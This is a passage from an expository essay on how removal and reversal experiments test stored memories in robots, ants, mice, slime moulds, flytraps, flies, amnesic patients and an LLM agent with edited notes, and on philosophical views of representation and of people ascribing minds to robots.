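A reversal therefore separates storage from support much better than a removal does. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a selective loss left a probability of only 0.59 that the component stores the cue. Suppose the engineer now sets the component to "right" after a left lamp, and the robot turns right on most trials. If the probability of this result is 0.8 when the component stores the cue and 0.02 otherwise, the probability that it stores the cue rises to 0.98.

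### Input, store or reading

Wrong turns don't prove that the engineer has changed the store. Swapping the two light sensors while the robot passes the lamp would change the input to the store, and swapping the wheel commands at the junction would change how the rest of the robot reads it. Either would send the robot the wrong way, just as flipping the component during the delay would.

The engineer can tell these apart by varying when the change starts and stops. If she puts the sensors back before the junction and the robot still turns the wrong way, something must have carried the wrong side across the delay. If the fault is in the wheel commands, the robot will also turn the wrong way while it can still see the lamp. Two changes can also cancel out. If both the sensors and the wheel commands are swapped, the robot stores the wrong side, turns away from it and ends up in the right place.

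A correct prediction of an animal's error is more convincing when the animal could err in more ways. With two sides to choose from, every error is a turn to the opposite side. With eight possible cue directions, shifting the stored direction by 45 degrees should send the animal to one particular place out of seven wrong ones. A stored distance can be wrong by any amount, so the experimenter can also predict the size of the error.

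### Ants on stilts

The Saharan desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders in search of food, then walks straight home. To do this, it must keep track of its direction, which it gets from the sky, and the distance it has walked. In 2006, the biologists Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether it measures distance by its strides.

Researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder along a straight channel. They then caught the ants at the feeder and either lengthened their legs by gluing on stilts made of pig bristles or shortened them by cutting them down to stumps. Each ant then set off for home with a piece of food in a second channel, parallel to the first. Ants in this channel walk steadily until they have gone about as far as the nest should be, then turn round and search back and forth. The centre of an ant's search shows how far away it took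 the nest to be.

An ant that measures distance by strides should take as many strides home as it took on the way out. Wittlinger and colleagues measured stride lengths by filming other ants with a high-speed camera. Normal ants walked 10.2 metres home, which is about 785 strides at 13.0 mm each. Multiplying that number of strides by the new stride lengths gives the predictions in the second row of the table. The third row shows how far the ants would have gone at their walking speeds if they had measured time instead.

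| | Normal legs | Stilts | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stride | 13.0 mm | 14.8 mm | 8.6 mm |
| Predicted distance home, measuring strides | 10.2 m | 11.6 m | 6.7 m |
| Predicted distance home, measuring time | 10.2 m | 9.5 m | 4.6 m |
| Observed distance home (median of 25 ants) | 10.2 m | 15.3 m | 5.75 m |

The ants on stumps stopped short, but this is weak evidence for the stride hypothesis. Ants that measured time would also have stopped short, because the stumps slowed them down, and injury alone might have had the same effect. The ants on stilts provide much stronger evidence. They walked slightly slower than normal ants, so either measuring time or being injured should have made them stop early, but they went about five metres too far.

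Wittlinger and colleagues then returned the ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and the ants on stumps at 10.25, almost exactly where normal ants did. Their legs were still altered, but their strides were now the same length on the way out and the way home. The effects cancelled out, as they did in the robot with swapped sensors and swapped wheel commands, which makes an explanation based on damage very hard to defend.

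The size of the errors fits less well. The ants on stilts overshot by 50%, though their strides were only about 14% longer. Wittlinger and colleagues thought walking speed might explain the gap, since ants take longer strides when they walk faster. Correcting for speed raised their prediction to 14.25 metres, which did not differ significantly from the observed distance. But they assumed a speed of 0.48 metres per second, and ants on stilts averaged only 0.29, so the close match is less convincing than it looks. *The desert ant odometer* (2007), the group's follow-up, describes a measure that takes account of stride length and walking speed, so the ant probably doesn't just count steps.

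This experiment changed neither the store nor its input. The ants had already walked out on normal legs, so whatever they had stored was correct. The new legs changed how far each stride took them on the way home, which means that the experiment changed the reading. To change the input instead, an experimenter could put an ant on stilts at the nest and take them off at the feeder. It would have taken fewer strides on the way out, so it should then stop short, at about 9 metres. (Stumps wouldn't allow this test, because nobody can put the legs back.)

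### Tipping a mouse's plan

ALM, the area that helps a mouse control its licking, seems to hold a plan for the coming lick during the delay. To test how ALM maintains this plan, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues disturbed its activity with light during the delay in a 2019 study and recorded how the activity changed afterward.

Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) explains the two main possibilities by comparing the activity to a ball. On flat ground, the ball stays wherever someone pushes it, so a network that works this way could hold any level of activity. If there are two valleys, the ball rolls into one or the other. A small push then has no lasting effect, but a push over the ridge between the valleys sends the ball into the other valley.

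A simple equation can model the two valleys. The activity, *x*, changes at a rate of *x* − *x*³, where *x* = 1 represents a left lick and *x* = −1 a right lick. At both values the rate is zero, so the activity stays there. If a disturbance pushes *x* from 1 down to 0.3, the rate is about 0.27 and the activity climbs back to 1. If it pushes *x* to −0.2, the rate is about −0.19 and the activity falls to −1. On flat ground the rate would be zero everywhere, so *x* would stay at 0.3 or −0.2.

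Inagaki and colleagues found that activity during the delay moved towards one of two end points, each corresponding to a direction of movement. It usually reached that end point despite the disturbance, but occasionally it switched to the other, and the mouse then made the wrong choice. They also considered whether single neurons might hold the plan by responding unusually slowly or firing in long bursts. The Simons Foundation reports that recordings from inside the cells showed no sign of either, which suggests that the plan is held by the connections between neurons.

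Recording the activity was essential here because a reversed plan and an erased one can produce the same score. Suppose a mouse normally scores 90%. If the light reverses the plan on 30% of trials, the mouse will be right on 10% of those and 90% of the rest, for an overall score of 66%. If the light erases the plan on 60% of trials, the mouse will guess on those and also score 66% overall. The experimenter can tell the two effects apart by sorting the trials by where the activity ended up. On trials where the activity reached the wrong end point, the mouse should score about 10% if the plan was reversed and about 50% if it was erased.

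This experiment changed the state of the store, but the experimenters didn't choose the new state. They disturbed the network, and its connections determined which stable state it settled into. A more direct test would push the activity towards a chosen side. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* came close to this by silencing one side of the colliculus to bias ALM. ALM neurons that preferred the side opposite the silenced colliculus became less active, while those that preferred the same side became more active.

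The colliculus also makes it harder to say where the plan is stored. If a disturbance in ALM also shifts activity in the colliculus, the colliculus might cause the wrong lick. The disturbance must still have started in ALM, so ALM's activity can influence the choice, but the two areas may store the plan jointly.

It is also unclear what an early disturbance changes. According to the models in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, ALM's activity reaches one of the two end points indirectly. The stimulus first drives a large but temporary swing in other patterns of activity, which amplifies the signal, and the activity settles later. If that's right, light at the start of the delay may interfere with the input to the store, while the same light a second later may change the stored plan. Comparing early and late disturbances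 would help distinguish these effects.

### Fear of a place where nothing happened

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a place where they had never received a shock. The experiment relied on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Only about 2–6% of its cells become active in any one place, and different places activate different sets.

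*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes mice with an added gene that made active cells produce channelrhodopsin, so that light could later excite them. A drug in the mice's food blocked channelrhodopsin production. By removing the drug for a single session, the experimenters could label only the cells active in that session.

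The experiment had three steps:

1. The mice explored a harmless box, A, without the drug, which labelled the cells active in A.
2. Back on the drug, they received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light activated the cells for A.
3. The experimenters put them back in A, and also in a new box, C, and measured how much they froze, which is what a frightened mouse does.

The mice froze in A but not in C, as expected if they had linked the activity of the A cells to the shock. Mice that had simply become more nervous would have frozen in C as well.

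Other researchers had already interfered with a fear memory by destroying or silencing a small set of cells in the amygdala, a region essential for learned fear. Their mice froze less, but a mouse might freeze less for many reasons, such as being restless or failing to notice where it is. It is much harder to find such alternative explanations when a mouse freezes more in one particular harmless box.

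Tests in B support the same interpretation. The mice froze less there than mice trained without the light, so activity in the A cells probably interfered with learning about B. Turning the light on in B made them freeze more. In another group, the experimenters labelled the A cells but left the light off during the shocks. For these mice, A was still a safe place, and turning the light on in B made them freeze less.

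The method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where 40–70% of cells become active in any one place. One possible reason is overlap. If the sets of cells active in each place are independent and each includes half the cells, half of the cells for A are also active in C, compared with only 4% in the dentate gyrus, where 4% of cells are active in each place. Light in CA1 may therefore have activated a mixture of cells that didn't represent any one place. Ramirez and colleagues add that CA1 neurons rely on precise timing, which the light would have disrupted.

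The light changed the input while the mice were learning, which changed the stored link between place and shock. The experimenters didn't change the reading of that link, since the mice froze in A with the light off. As they point out, they linked an existing memory of A to a shock rather than creating a memory from nothing.

Freezing also shows only which box the mice feared, not whether they had stored a shock happening there or just a bad association with the place. The review *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* cautions that it is still unclear whether artificial activation involves the same memory content as natural recall. A wider range of tests would help, but *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that the main findings about these cells come almost entirely from experiments on fear. For example, if the mice had learned that A contained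 food on the left, an experimenter could try to change the stored location to the right and see where they looked.

### Editing an agent's notes

A memory written in English is much easier to change. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied Eko, a software agent that uses a large language model to control a body on a simulated island. They left 13 copies of Eko on the island for 30 hours each with no task. Every hour, the program cleared the model's record of the session and reset the island, but it kept the text files of Eko's notes. An Eko could therefore use what it had learned in an earlier session only through these files.

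After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four one-hour tasks. They then chose three agents, deleted every mention of one belief or technique from each agent's notes, and compared the edited agents with intact copies.

| Agent | Deleted from its notes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | Throwing the rock hard creates new blocks | Built two towers instead of six, with no change on the other three tasks |
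| Agent 7 | A false belief that placing blocks is an unreliable way to stack them, so it is better to throw them | Built a taller tower |
| Agent 1 | Throwing a block in mid-jump sends it higher | Took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest peak, but got more objects onto it when that was the task |

The first result matches what we would expect if the agent didn't know how to make more blocks. Each tower needed five blocks and the island started with 12, which is enough for exactly two towers. General damage to the notes might also have lowered the score, but there would be no reason to expect it to limit the agent to exactly two towers or to leave performance on the other tasks unchanged.

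The improvement in the second agent is even harder to explain as damage. Its note was wrong, since placing blocks works, and without the note the agent no longer had a reason to avoid the better method. The third agent did worse at one task and better at another. Cloos and colleagues suggest it went back to placing objects by hand, which is slower than throwing them but more reliable.

The results come from three selected agents, with five runs of each version on each task. The five runs all test the same notes, so they don't show how often the edit would work on another agent's notes. They are also too few to show that the other three tasks were completely unaffected. Even if every intact run had beaten every edited run, the p-value would have been about 0.008, above the roughly 0.004 that a strict correction for the 12 comparisons would require. The agreement between the results and what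 the notes said is more persuasive than the statistics.

An edited agent can also relearn the technique. Two of the 13 agents with no earlier experience built more than two towers in their hour, which required discovering how to make blocks. A longer test might therefore have shown a smaller effect.

All three edits changed the store directly and more precisely than the removals from SimpleARM, which took out a whole kind of note at once, but they were still deletions. The obvious next experiment is to write something false into an agent's notes and predict what it will do. For example, a good builder with Agent 7's false belief copied into its notes should start throwing blocks at its towers.

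### What makes a state a representation

A component can pass a reversal test without obviously representing anything. Philosophers usually require a representation to carry information about something, to guide behaviour because it carries that information, and to be capable of being wrong.

An experimenter can check the first requirement by recording the component's state. If a component in the junction robot matches the side of the lamp on 90% of trials, it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, out of a possible 1 bit. The memory units in Miglino's robots would not meet this requirement if they worked only as a timer. The experimenter can check the second requirement by changing the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

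It is harder to test whether a stored state is wrong, because that depends on what the state is supposed to represent. Suppose the component enters its "left" state after a left lamp, or when an engineer flips it. The flipped state is wrong if it represents the left lamp, but not if it represents "left lamp or engineer". The state carries information about both, so information alone can't settle which one it represents. We also need a reason to say that its function is to track the lamp, such as that evolution or a designer kept it because tracking the lamp got the robot to its goal.

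In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey argued that many states that scientists call representations are only causal relays. Something in the world sets the state, the state causes a response, and calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

Railway points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, show how serious this objection is for the delay test. A signaller sets the points to the left and goes home. An hour later, a train arrives and goes left. The points carry information about what the signaller did and guide the train in the signaller's absence. Reversing them would send the train to the wrong town, and removing them would make it fail in a different way, just as in the robot. Yet hardly anyone would say that the points represent the signaller's decision, because the positions of the rails and wheels explain everything the train does.

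Ramsey accepted that some internal structures represent the world in the way maps or models do. Their parts stand for parts of the world, and the system uses the relations between those parts to work out what to do. He thought that a state that merely responds to something and triggers a reaction doesn't represent in this way.

Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, defended a less demanding view in 2018. On his account, representations help to explain how a system succeeds, and why it sometimes fails, at something that evolution, learning or a similar process has shaped it to do. The junction robot reaches its goal from many starting positions and despite noise in its sensors. A complete description of its circuits would explain why it turned left on a given trial, but not why turning left got it to the goal, because that depends on whether the state in the circuit matched the lamp outside.

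This is a good reply to the claim that talk of representation adds nothing. But a supporter of Ramsey can accept all of its points about the lamp and still call the component a relay, since a relay can also help a system succeed by matching something outside it. Part of the disagreement is about how much a state has to do to count as a representation, though the experiments can still show how much each state does.

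ALM's activity is the closest to a relay. It carries information about the coming lick, and the mouse's choice follows the activity even when the activity has switched to the wrong end point. On Shea's view, that is probably enough for it to count as a representation, since training shaped the mice to lick the correct side and the activity helps to explain when they succeed. But the activity seems to be a plan, which isn't false in the way that a description is. A plan to lick left is a mistake only because the cue called for a lick to the right. On Ramsey's view, ALM could be a switch that the cue sets one way or the other.

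The cells for box A do somewhat more than a relay would. Their activity produced no fear at first but did later, so they don't trigger one fixed response. When light activated them in box B, their activity was also wrong in a clear sense, because it indicated a place where the mouse wasn't. The mice later froze in A without any light, so the artificial activity must have been similar enough to the natural activity for fear to transfer from one to the other. This is evidence against the relay view's possible explanation that the mice learned to fear the artificial activity only as a signal, as they might learn to fear a sound. These results fit Shea's account well, but they don't meet Ramsey's standard unless the mouse also uses the cells as part of a map, for instance to find a new route out of the box.

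Eko's notes meet all the usual requirements for representations, and one note was plainly false. The notes are also more than relays, because the model can combine a note about making blocks with a goal that nobody had mentioned when it wrote the note. But the notes are in English, and English speakers had already given the words their meanings, which is also why a diary represents events. The result is therefore very little evidence about whether any state inside the language model is a representation. Whether Eko remembers anything is a further question.

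The ants probably come closest to what Ramsey had in mind. A desert ant combines its distances and directions into a direct route home that it has never walked before, so its running total seems to stand in for its position, as a mark on a map would. The total also led ants with altered legs to the wrong place, in the direction the stride hypothesis predicts. However, the channel experiment tested only distance, and a simple counter that went up on the way out and down on the way home could have produced the same errors. The experiment also didn't identify which part of the ant stores the total. If someone found that part and could add 100 strides to the total at the feeder, an ant on normal legs should walk about 1.3 metres past its nest.

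## From a memory mechanism to a mental property

Most people would accept that a desert ant remembers how far it has walked. Remembering, like believing and experiencing, is a mental property that we ascribe to a whole animal or machine. Yet some organisms without a nervous system can also act on information about the past, and experimenters can stop them from doing so by interfering with whatever carries that information. Few people think these organisms have minds. Either a successful removal test shows less about minds than it seems to, or remembering is more widespread than most people think.

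### A slime mould's trail

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei. It flows towards food it senses chemically and leaves behind a trail of translucent slime. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether this trail helps the slime mould avoid places it has already searched.

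They first offered slime moulds a Y-shaped maze with the same food at the end of each arm. When only one arm had slime, 39 out of 40 took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the slime moulds crossed it and showed no preference.

Reid and colleagues then put a U-shaped barrier between a slime mould and some sugar. The sugar spread through the jelly under the barrier and drew the slime mould into the U. To get out, the slime mould had to move away from the sugar for a while. Half the dishes had a clean surface, and the other half were already covered in slime, so the slime mould's own trail no longer marked where it had been. The table shows how many slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours, with and without the barrier.

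| | No barrier | U-shaped barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean surface | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Surface covered in slime | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 8 of 24 (33.3%) |

The selective loss is (95.8 − 33.3) − (92.3 − 93.8) = 64 points. With the barrier in place, slime moulds on covered surfaces also spent almost ten times as long on their own trails as those on uncovered surfaces, though their average speed was normal. These results make it unlikely that the coating slowed them down or stopped them from sensing the sugar. But a slime mould hardly has to steer when there is no barrier, so the coating might have made steering harder without affecting those trials. A winding channel with only one way forward could test this, because it would require as much steering but no record of past visits.

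The slime that Reid and colleagues put in the Y-maze came from another culture of the same laboratory stock, so the slime moulds avoided an arm they had never entered. They were responding to what was, in effect, a false record of their own movements. This is better evidence than the coating alone that the slime carries the information.

This is external memory, since the record of past visits lies outside the cell. Reid, Beekman and colleagues found in *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions* that slime moulds also avoid food patches they have already exploited. Reid and colleagues think chemical trails like these evolved before internal memory. The experiments show that such a trail can work without neurons, but not that it came first, because today's slime moulds have been evolving for as long as any animal has.

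### A flytrap's first touch

A Venus flytrap keeps its record of a touch inside the leaf. The trap usually closes only if something touches its sensitive hairs twice within about 30 seconds, so the first touch must leave a trace that lasts until the second. In 2020, Hiraku Suda and colleagues reported an experiment on flytraps with an added gene that made calcium in their cells visible. After one touch, the calcium level in the leaf rose and then gradually fell. A second touch, if it came soon enough, raised the calcium to a level at which the trap closed.

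To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each touch adds 10 units of calcium, the amount halves every 30 seconds, and the trap closes at 15 units. A second touch 20 seconds after the first brings the total to 16.3 units, so the trap closes. If the second touch comes 40 seconds after the first, the total reaches only 14.0 units and the trap stays open.

Chemicals that interfere with calcium signals can stop a Venus flytrap from closing, as we would expect if calcium stores the memory of the first touch. However, calcium also helps the plant respond to each touch, so the failure to close doesn't show that the chemicals impair only memory. An experimenter would need to lower calcium only between the two touches. It would also help to check that the treated trap can still close, for example by applying a large electric charge, which can close it without any touches.

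### Weak test or widespread memory?

Some people accept that these organisms have memory but deny that memory requires a mind. Susan Milius, reporting the slime mould experiment for Science News, wrote that "you don't really need a mind to make spatial memories". Philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think any cognitive process must involve states that stand for something without anyone having assigned them a meaning. A slime trail could easily fail that condition, much as a footprint preserves information about a walker without being anyone's thought about the walk.

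Others think this should no longer surprise us. Pamela Lyon, who defends the idea of "basal cognition", argues that living things could sense, remember and decide long before neurons evolved, and that nervous systems extended these abilities. The philosophy blog post *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012) goes further, treating the slime trail as a case of a mind extending into its surroundings. In stigmergy, marks left by earlier activity guide later activity, as when ants follow a scent trail.

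Part of this disagreement is about the word "remember", but the experiments limit what either side can claim. Reid and colleagues call the slime mould's avoidance a choice because it crosses slime when both arms contain it. A fixed tendency to move away from slime would produce the same behaviour, since the slime would repel it equally from both arms. It would be more impressive if a slime mould could use one record for different purposes, such as avoiding its trail when searching for food and following that trail back when the only food was behind it.

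The flytrap's calcium holds even less information. It reflects how recently and how often something touched the trap, but the plant can't use it to work out where the insect went. So the removal test can detect a carrier of past information in an organism with very little flexibility. Slime moulds and flytraps remember if remembering requires only such a carrier, but if it requires the flexibility that Hunter saw in children, the removal test must be combined with other evidence for any organism.

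### Trace conditioning in amnesic patients

The claim that an animal experiences its memory is much harder to support. One argument for it comes from learning that requires a person to connect two events separated by a gap. In eyeblink conditioning, a sound comes before a puff of air to the eye, and after enough repetitions the person starts to blink at the sound. In trace conditioning, a silent gap separates the sound from the puff. In delay conditioning, despite its name, the sound is still playing when the puff arrives, so there is no gap to bridge.

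Rabbits need the hippocampus for trace conditioning with a half-second gap, and rats need it with a quarter-second gap. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported a study comparing four people with amnesia, whose memory for facts and events was severely impaired, with healthy volunteers. The participants heard a tone and a burst of white noise, only one of which predicted the puff of air. Over six blocks of 20 trials, Clark and Squire measured how much more often people blinked at the predictive sound than at the other. Afterwards, they used a true–false questionnaire to test whether the healthy participants had noticed which sound came before the puff.

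| Participants | Learned when there was a gap? | Learned when there was no gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and aware of the relationship | Yes (7 people) | Yes (7 people) |
| Healthy but unaware of it | No (7 people) | Yes (3 people) |
| Amnesic | No (4 people) | Yes (4 people) |

The patients had a selective deficit, as monkeys with prefrontal lesions do on delayed response tasks. The study became famous because healthy people who hadn't noticed the relationship showed the same pattern. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* quotes Clark and Squire's conclusion that trace conditioning "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge".

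Three people are far too few to show that awareness makes no difference when there is no gap. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments that used the same procedure as Clark and Squire's group. In both, only people who had noticed the relationship learned it, with or without a gap. If that is right, awareness goes with learning the relationship in general, not with bridging a gap in particular.

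Much depends on how researchers decide who was aware. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, which reviews both sides, the psychologists Peter Lovibond and David Shanks argued that studies of unconscious delay conditioning had used poor measures that underestimated awareness. For example, a person might notice halfway through that the tone comes before the puff, lose interest, and answer badly on a questionnaire at the end. *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, a commentary on the 1998 study, also stresses that awareness is difficult to assess, and raises the question of whether researchers had shown it to be necessary for learning, sufficient, or both.

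The correlation also doesn't show the direction of cause and effect. People might learn to blink because they notice the relationship, or notice it partly because they have started to blink. Clark and Squire therefore tried to control awareness in a follow-up, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, by explaining the relationship to some people and giving others a demanding second task. In another study by the same group, asking people to predict the puff made them more aware and improved their conditioning, while asking them to predict their own blinks reduced both.

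These experiments make it harder to argue that awareness is just a by-product of blinking. But a demanding task also uses up attention and short-term memory, which people may need to keep a sound in mind until the puff arrives. Predicting the puff also directs attention to the relevant events. So attention could explain both the awareness and the learning, even if awareness itself doesn't contribute to learning.

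### From people to flies

Verbal report lets researchers study the link between trace conditioning and awareness in people by comparing participants' reports with their blinks. If a participant says that the tone came before the puff, we have good reason to treat that as a sign of conscious knowledge, because people generally can't describe a relationship they haven't noticed.

Even in people, the awareness measured in these studies is knowing how two events are related. The amnesic patients failed to learn across the gap, but they still had experiences: they were awake and could hear the sounds and feel the puffs. Failure at trace conditioning is therefore poor evidence that an animal lacks experience. Success might be evidence that it has experience, but only if we also assume that the link found in people holds in that animal.

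Experiments on fruit flies show why this premise matters. In 2022, Dhruv Grover and colleagues reported that flies can learn to associate a visual pattern with an unpleasant event that comes after a gap, which is called trace conditioning. Ring neurons in the fly's brain stayed active during the gap, and distracting the fly disrupted this activity. Interfering with one type of dopamine receptor in these neurons impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, in which the pattern and the event overlap.

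This is a good example of a selective deficit, and the similarities to mammals are striking. People who think trace conditioning requires consciousness will take the result as evidence that flies are conscious, but those who doubt that flies are conscious can take it as evidence that trace conditioning doesn't require consciousness. Bridging a gap in time is not hard in principle, since two fading signals were enough for Gershenson's simulated prey to associate a red spot with a predator it met afterwards.

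We can illustrate the effect of the premise with invented numbers. Suppose someone thinks that flies have experiences with probability 0.3, and that a fly with experiences would learn across a gap with probability 0.9. If a fly without experiences would do so with probability 0.1, the result raises the probability that flies have experiences to 0.79. If a fly without experiences would do so with probability 0.8, the result raises it only to 0.33. The experiment on flies is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to choose between 0.1 and 0.8.

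In 2020, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a more cautious premise, that conscious perception makes a group of abilities easier. These may include trace conditioning and quickly relearning a rule after it reverses. Researchers could look for conditions in which an animal still responds to a stimulus but loses all these abilities at once, as people might when a stimulus is too brief to see consciously. If the abilities appeared and disappeared together, that would be better evidence of conscious perception than trace conditioning alone. This evidence would still rely on an analogy with people, but a much more detailed one.

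### What three philosophical views conclude

Suppose the junction robot has given the predicted results in both the removal test and the reversal test. Philosophers who accept these results can still disagree about whether the robot remembers the lamp.

Functionalists, such as Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, hold that a state is mental because of its role, whatever it is made of. The role consists of what causes the state, how it interacts with other states, and what it makes the system do. A successful ablation is direct evidence about such a role, so functionalists have the most reason to care about it. But the robot's component fills only a small part of the role that memory has in a person. A person who remembers a lamp can also describe it, doubt the memory, and use it in a plan unrelated to turning. Functionalists can therefore disagree about whether the robot remembers, depending on how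 much of the role they require. They can also disagree about whether it has experiences, since only some of them think the right role is enough for that.

Interpretationists look at the behaviour of the whole system. Daniel Dennett introduced the "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) explains that Dennett counts something as an intentional system if this way of predicting it is useful and works in a wide range of cases. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because saying that it "wants" the room at 73 degrees doesn't help us predict it any better. Dennett thought that a chess computer did qualify, because predicting its moves in any other way is practically impossible.

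On this view, an ablation matters mainly because it changes which predictions succeed. After the removal, anyone who assumes that the robot can't remember the lamp will correctly predict that it will guess at the junction but still turn correctly when the lamp is in view. We can reasonably call Gershenson's prey forgetful for the same reason. But the junction robot is much more like the thermostat than the chess computer, since anyone who knows the state of one component can predict the turn. It also matters little to Dennett whether the cue is stored in a circuit or in the robot's position in the corridor, as long as the behaviour is equally rich.

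People who think experience depends on biology think no ablation of a robot could show that it has a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends this position with arguments from Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop, who in 2011 criticised "tin-can robotics", the idea that a robot with enough sensors and flexible enough behaviour would come to understand things. On their view, such a robot only converts inputs into outputs according to a program. They imagined a "zombie mouse" that finds food and avoids predators exactly as a real mouse does but has no inner life. A real mouse, like other living things, also produces and maintains its own parts, while someone else makes and assembles a robot's.

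A zombie mouse would pass every delay test and fail every removal test just as an ordinary mouse would, so the tests can't rule out such a creature, if one is possible. A functionalist will deny that it is. A mouse's production of its own parts is a real biological difference, but connecting it to experience requires a further argument. Slime moulds and flytraps also produce their own parts, so this can't be sufficient for a mind unless they have minds too. If it is only necessary, we still need to know what else a mouse has. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes the zombie mouse as a tin-can robot made of biological components, which suggests that the organisation matters more than the material. In that case, a machine that repaired and rebuilt itself might meet the condition.

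### Does the animal remember, or its brain?

In 2003, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection, which applies even to experiments on people. They argued that neuroscientists often describe the brain as doing things that only a whole animal can do, a mistake they called the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". A person remembers where she left her keys, but on their view it makes no more sense to say that her hippocampus remembers than to say that one gear of a clock tells the time. We judge whether someone remembers by what they say and do, and a hippocampus doesn't say or do anything of that kind.

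Carvalho and Nolfi's simplest robot, which stored the cue in its distance from the wall, supports this objection. If anything remembered the beacons, it was the robot, and it would be very odd to say that the distance remembered them.

Dennett replied that scientists who talk this way don't mean that a part of the brain remembers as a person does. They explain an ability by dividing the work among parts that do simpler versions of it, until the parts are so simple that nobody would think they have minds. Words like "store" and "signal" are useful at the intermediate stages. This defence is reasonable, but it works only if the scientist can say what the simpler version is, for example by replacing "the prefrontal cortex remembers the cue" with "activity in the prefrontal cortex differs according to where the cue was".

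An experimenter can accept most of what Bennett and Hacker say without losing any results. The monkey remembers, and activity in some part of its brain helps to explain how. An ablation can still show what the monkey can no longer do, and Bennett and Hacker think we should use this kind of evidence to decide whether it remembers. Their objection does rule out inferring "this part remembers" directly from "this part stores the cue".

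### When people ascribe minds to robots

People often talk about robots as if they had minds, and this can seem to be evidence that some of them do. Thellman and Ziemke distinguish four questions that researchers tend to run together:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- What mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing mental states help people to predict what a robot will do?

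People can describe something in mental terms without believing that it has mental states. We explain a cartoon by saying that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks, but we don't think he has feelings. Someone might likewise say that a robot "wants" to reach its charger, predict its path correctly, and deny that it wants anything. Thellman and Ziemke found plenty of evidence that people describe robots in this way, but very little on whether it helps them predict what robots will do. They suggest testing this by asking people to predict the behavior of a robot with a false belief. For example, a robot sees an object in one place, someone moves it while the robot is away, and people predict where the robot will look.

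Edoardo Datteri, a philosopher of science, thinks the questions are more closely connected. In *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, Datteri (2024) argues that attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it. On this view, someone who jokingly calls a robot hungry has not attributed hunger to it. This is partly a choice of definition, but it is a useful reminder that people's words don't establish what they believe. Datteri (2026) adds that most studies of the intentional stance measure only whether people ascribe mental states to a robot, not whether they also treat it as rational, which Dennett's stance requires.

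Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 Swedish speakers whether robots have genuine thoughts and intentions. For today's robots, 47 said no, 16 didn't know and 3 said yes. Asked whether robots could ever have them, 34 said no, 20 didn't know and 12 said yes. After considering 15 statements about minds and machines, including one on whether thinking requires a nervous system, 60 of the 66 gave the same answer about possible robots as before. This was a small pilot with a convenience sample, so the exact proportions don't mean much. But it shows that people who readily use mental language about robots may deny, when asked, that the language is literally true.

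Appearance and presentation can also change what people say about a machine without changing how it works. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three household robots and found that people expected more explanations in mental terms from the more human-like ones. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* offers a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency to explain a robot's behavior in mental terms. People see pictures of a humanoid robot and rate a mental and a mechanical explanation of what it is doing.

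Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a system to study the effect of a robot's own words. A simulated wheeled robot drives around a bookshop or a small flat, and a language model explains the robot's actions in one of three styles. When a user sent the robot to the wellness shelf, it said in the mental style that it believed it knew where it was going. In the purpose-based style, it said the goal of its movement was to reach the shelf. In the mechanical style, it listed numbers and commands.

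The plan is to show people the same video with different explanations, or with none, and compare what they ascribe to the robot. Pisaneschi and colleagues present example conversations but no data from participants, so we don't yet know how much the words matter. Using the same video is important because the language model that chooses the robot's actions also receives the style as an input, so in separate live runs the robot might behave differently as well as talk differently.

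The conversations also show how little we can learn about a robot's mechanism from its description of itself. The robot does store its position with a confidence level and a source, so its statement that it is 95% confident of where it is corresponds to something inside it. But when a user sent it to the bed, it called the bed a cosy spot where it could rest, though nothing in its design gives it a need for rest. The mechanical style isn't reliable either. On the way to the wellness shelf, the robot reported the shelf's coordinates as its speed.

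An ablation could separate these cases. If an experimenter deleted the stored position, a robot that relied on it should get lost, and a truthful report should change too. If the robot still said it believed it knew the way, that would be evidence about the language model's usual output, not about a state that guides the robot. Even a truthful report wouldn't show that the robot believes anything the way people do, but it would connect the words to the mechanism, which people's impressions of the robot can't do.

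### Removing parts from agents built on theories of consciousness

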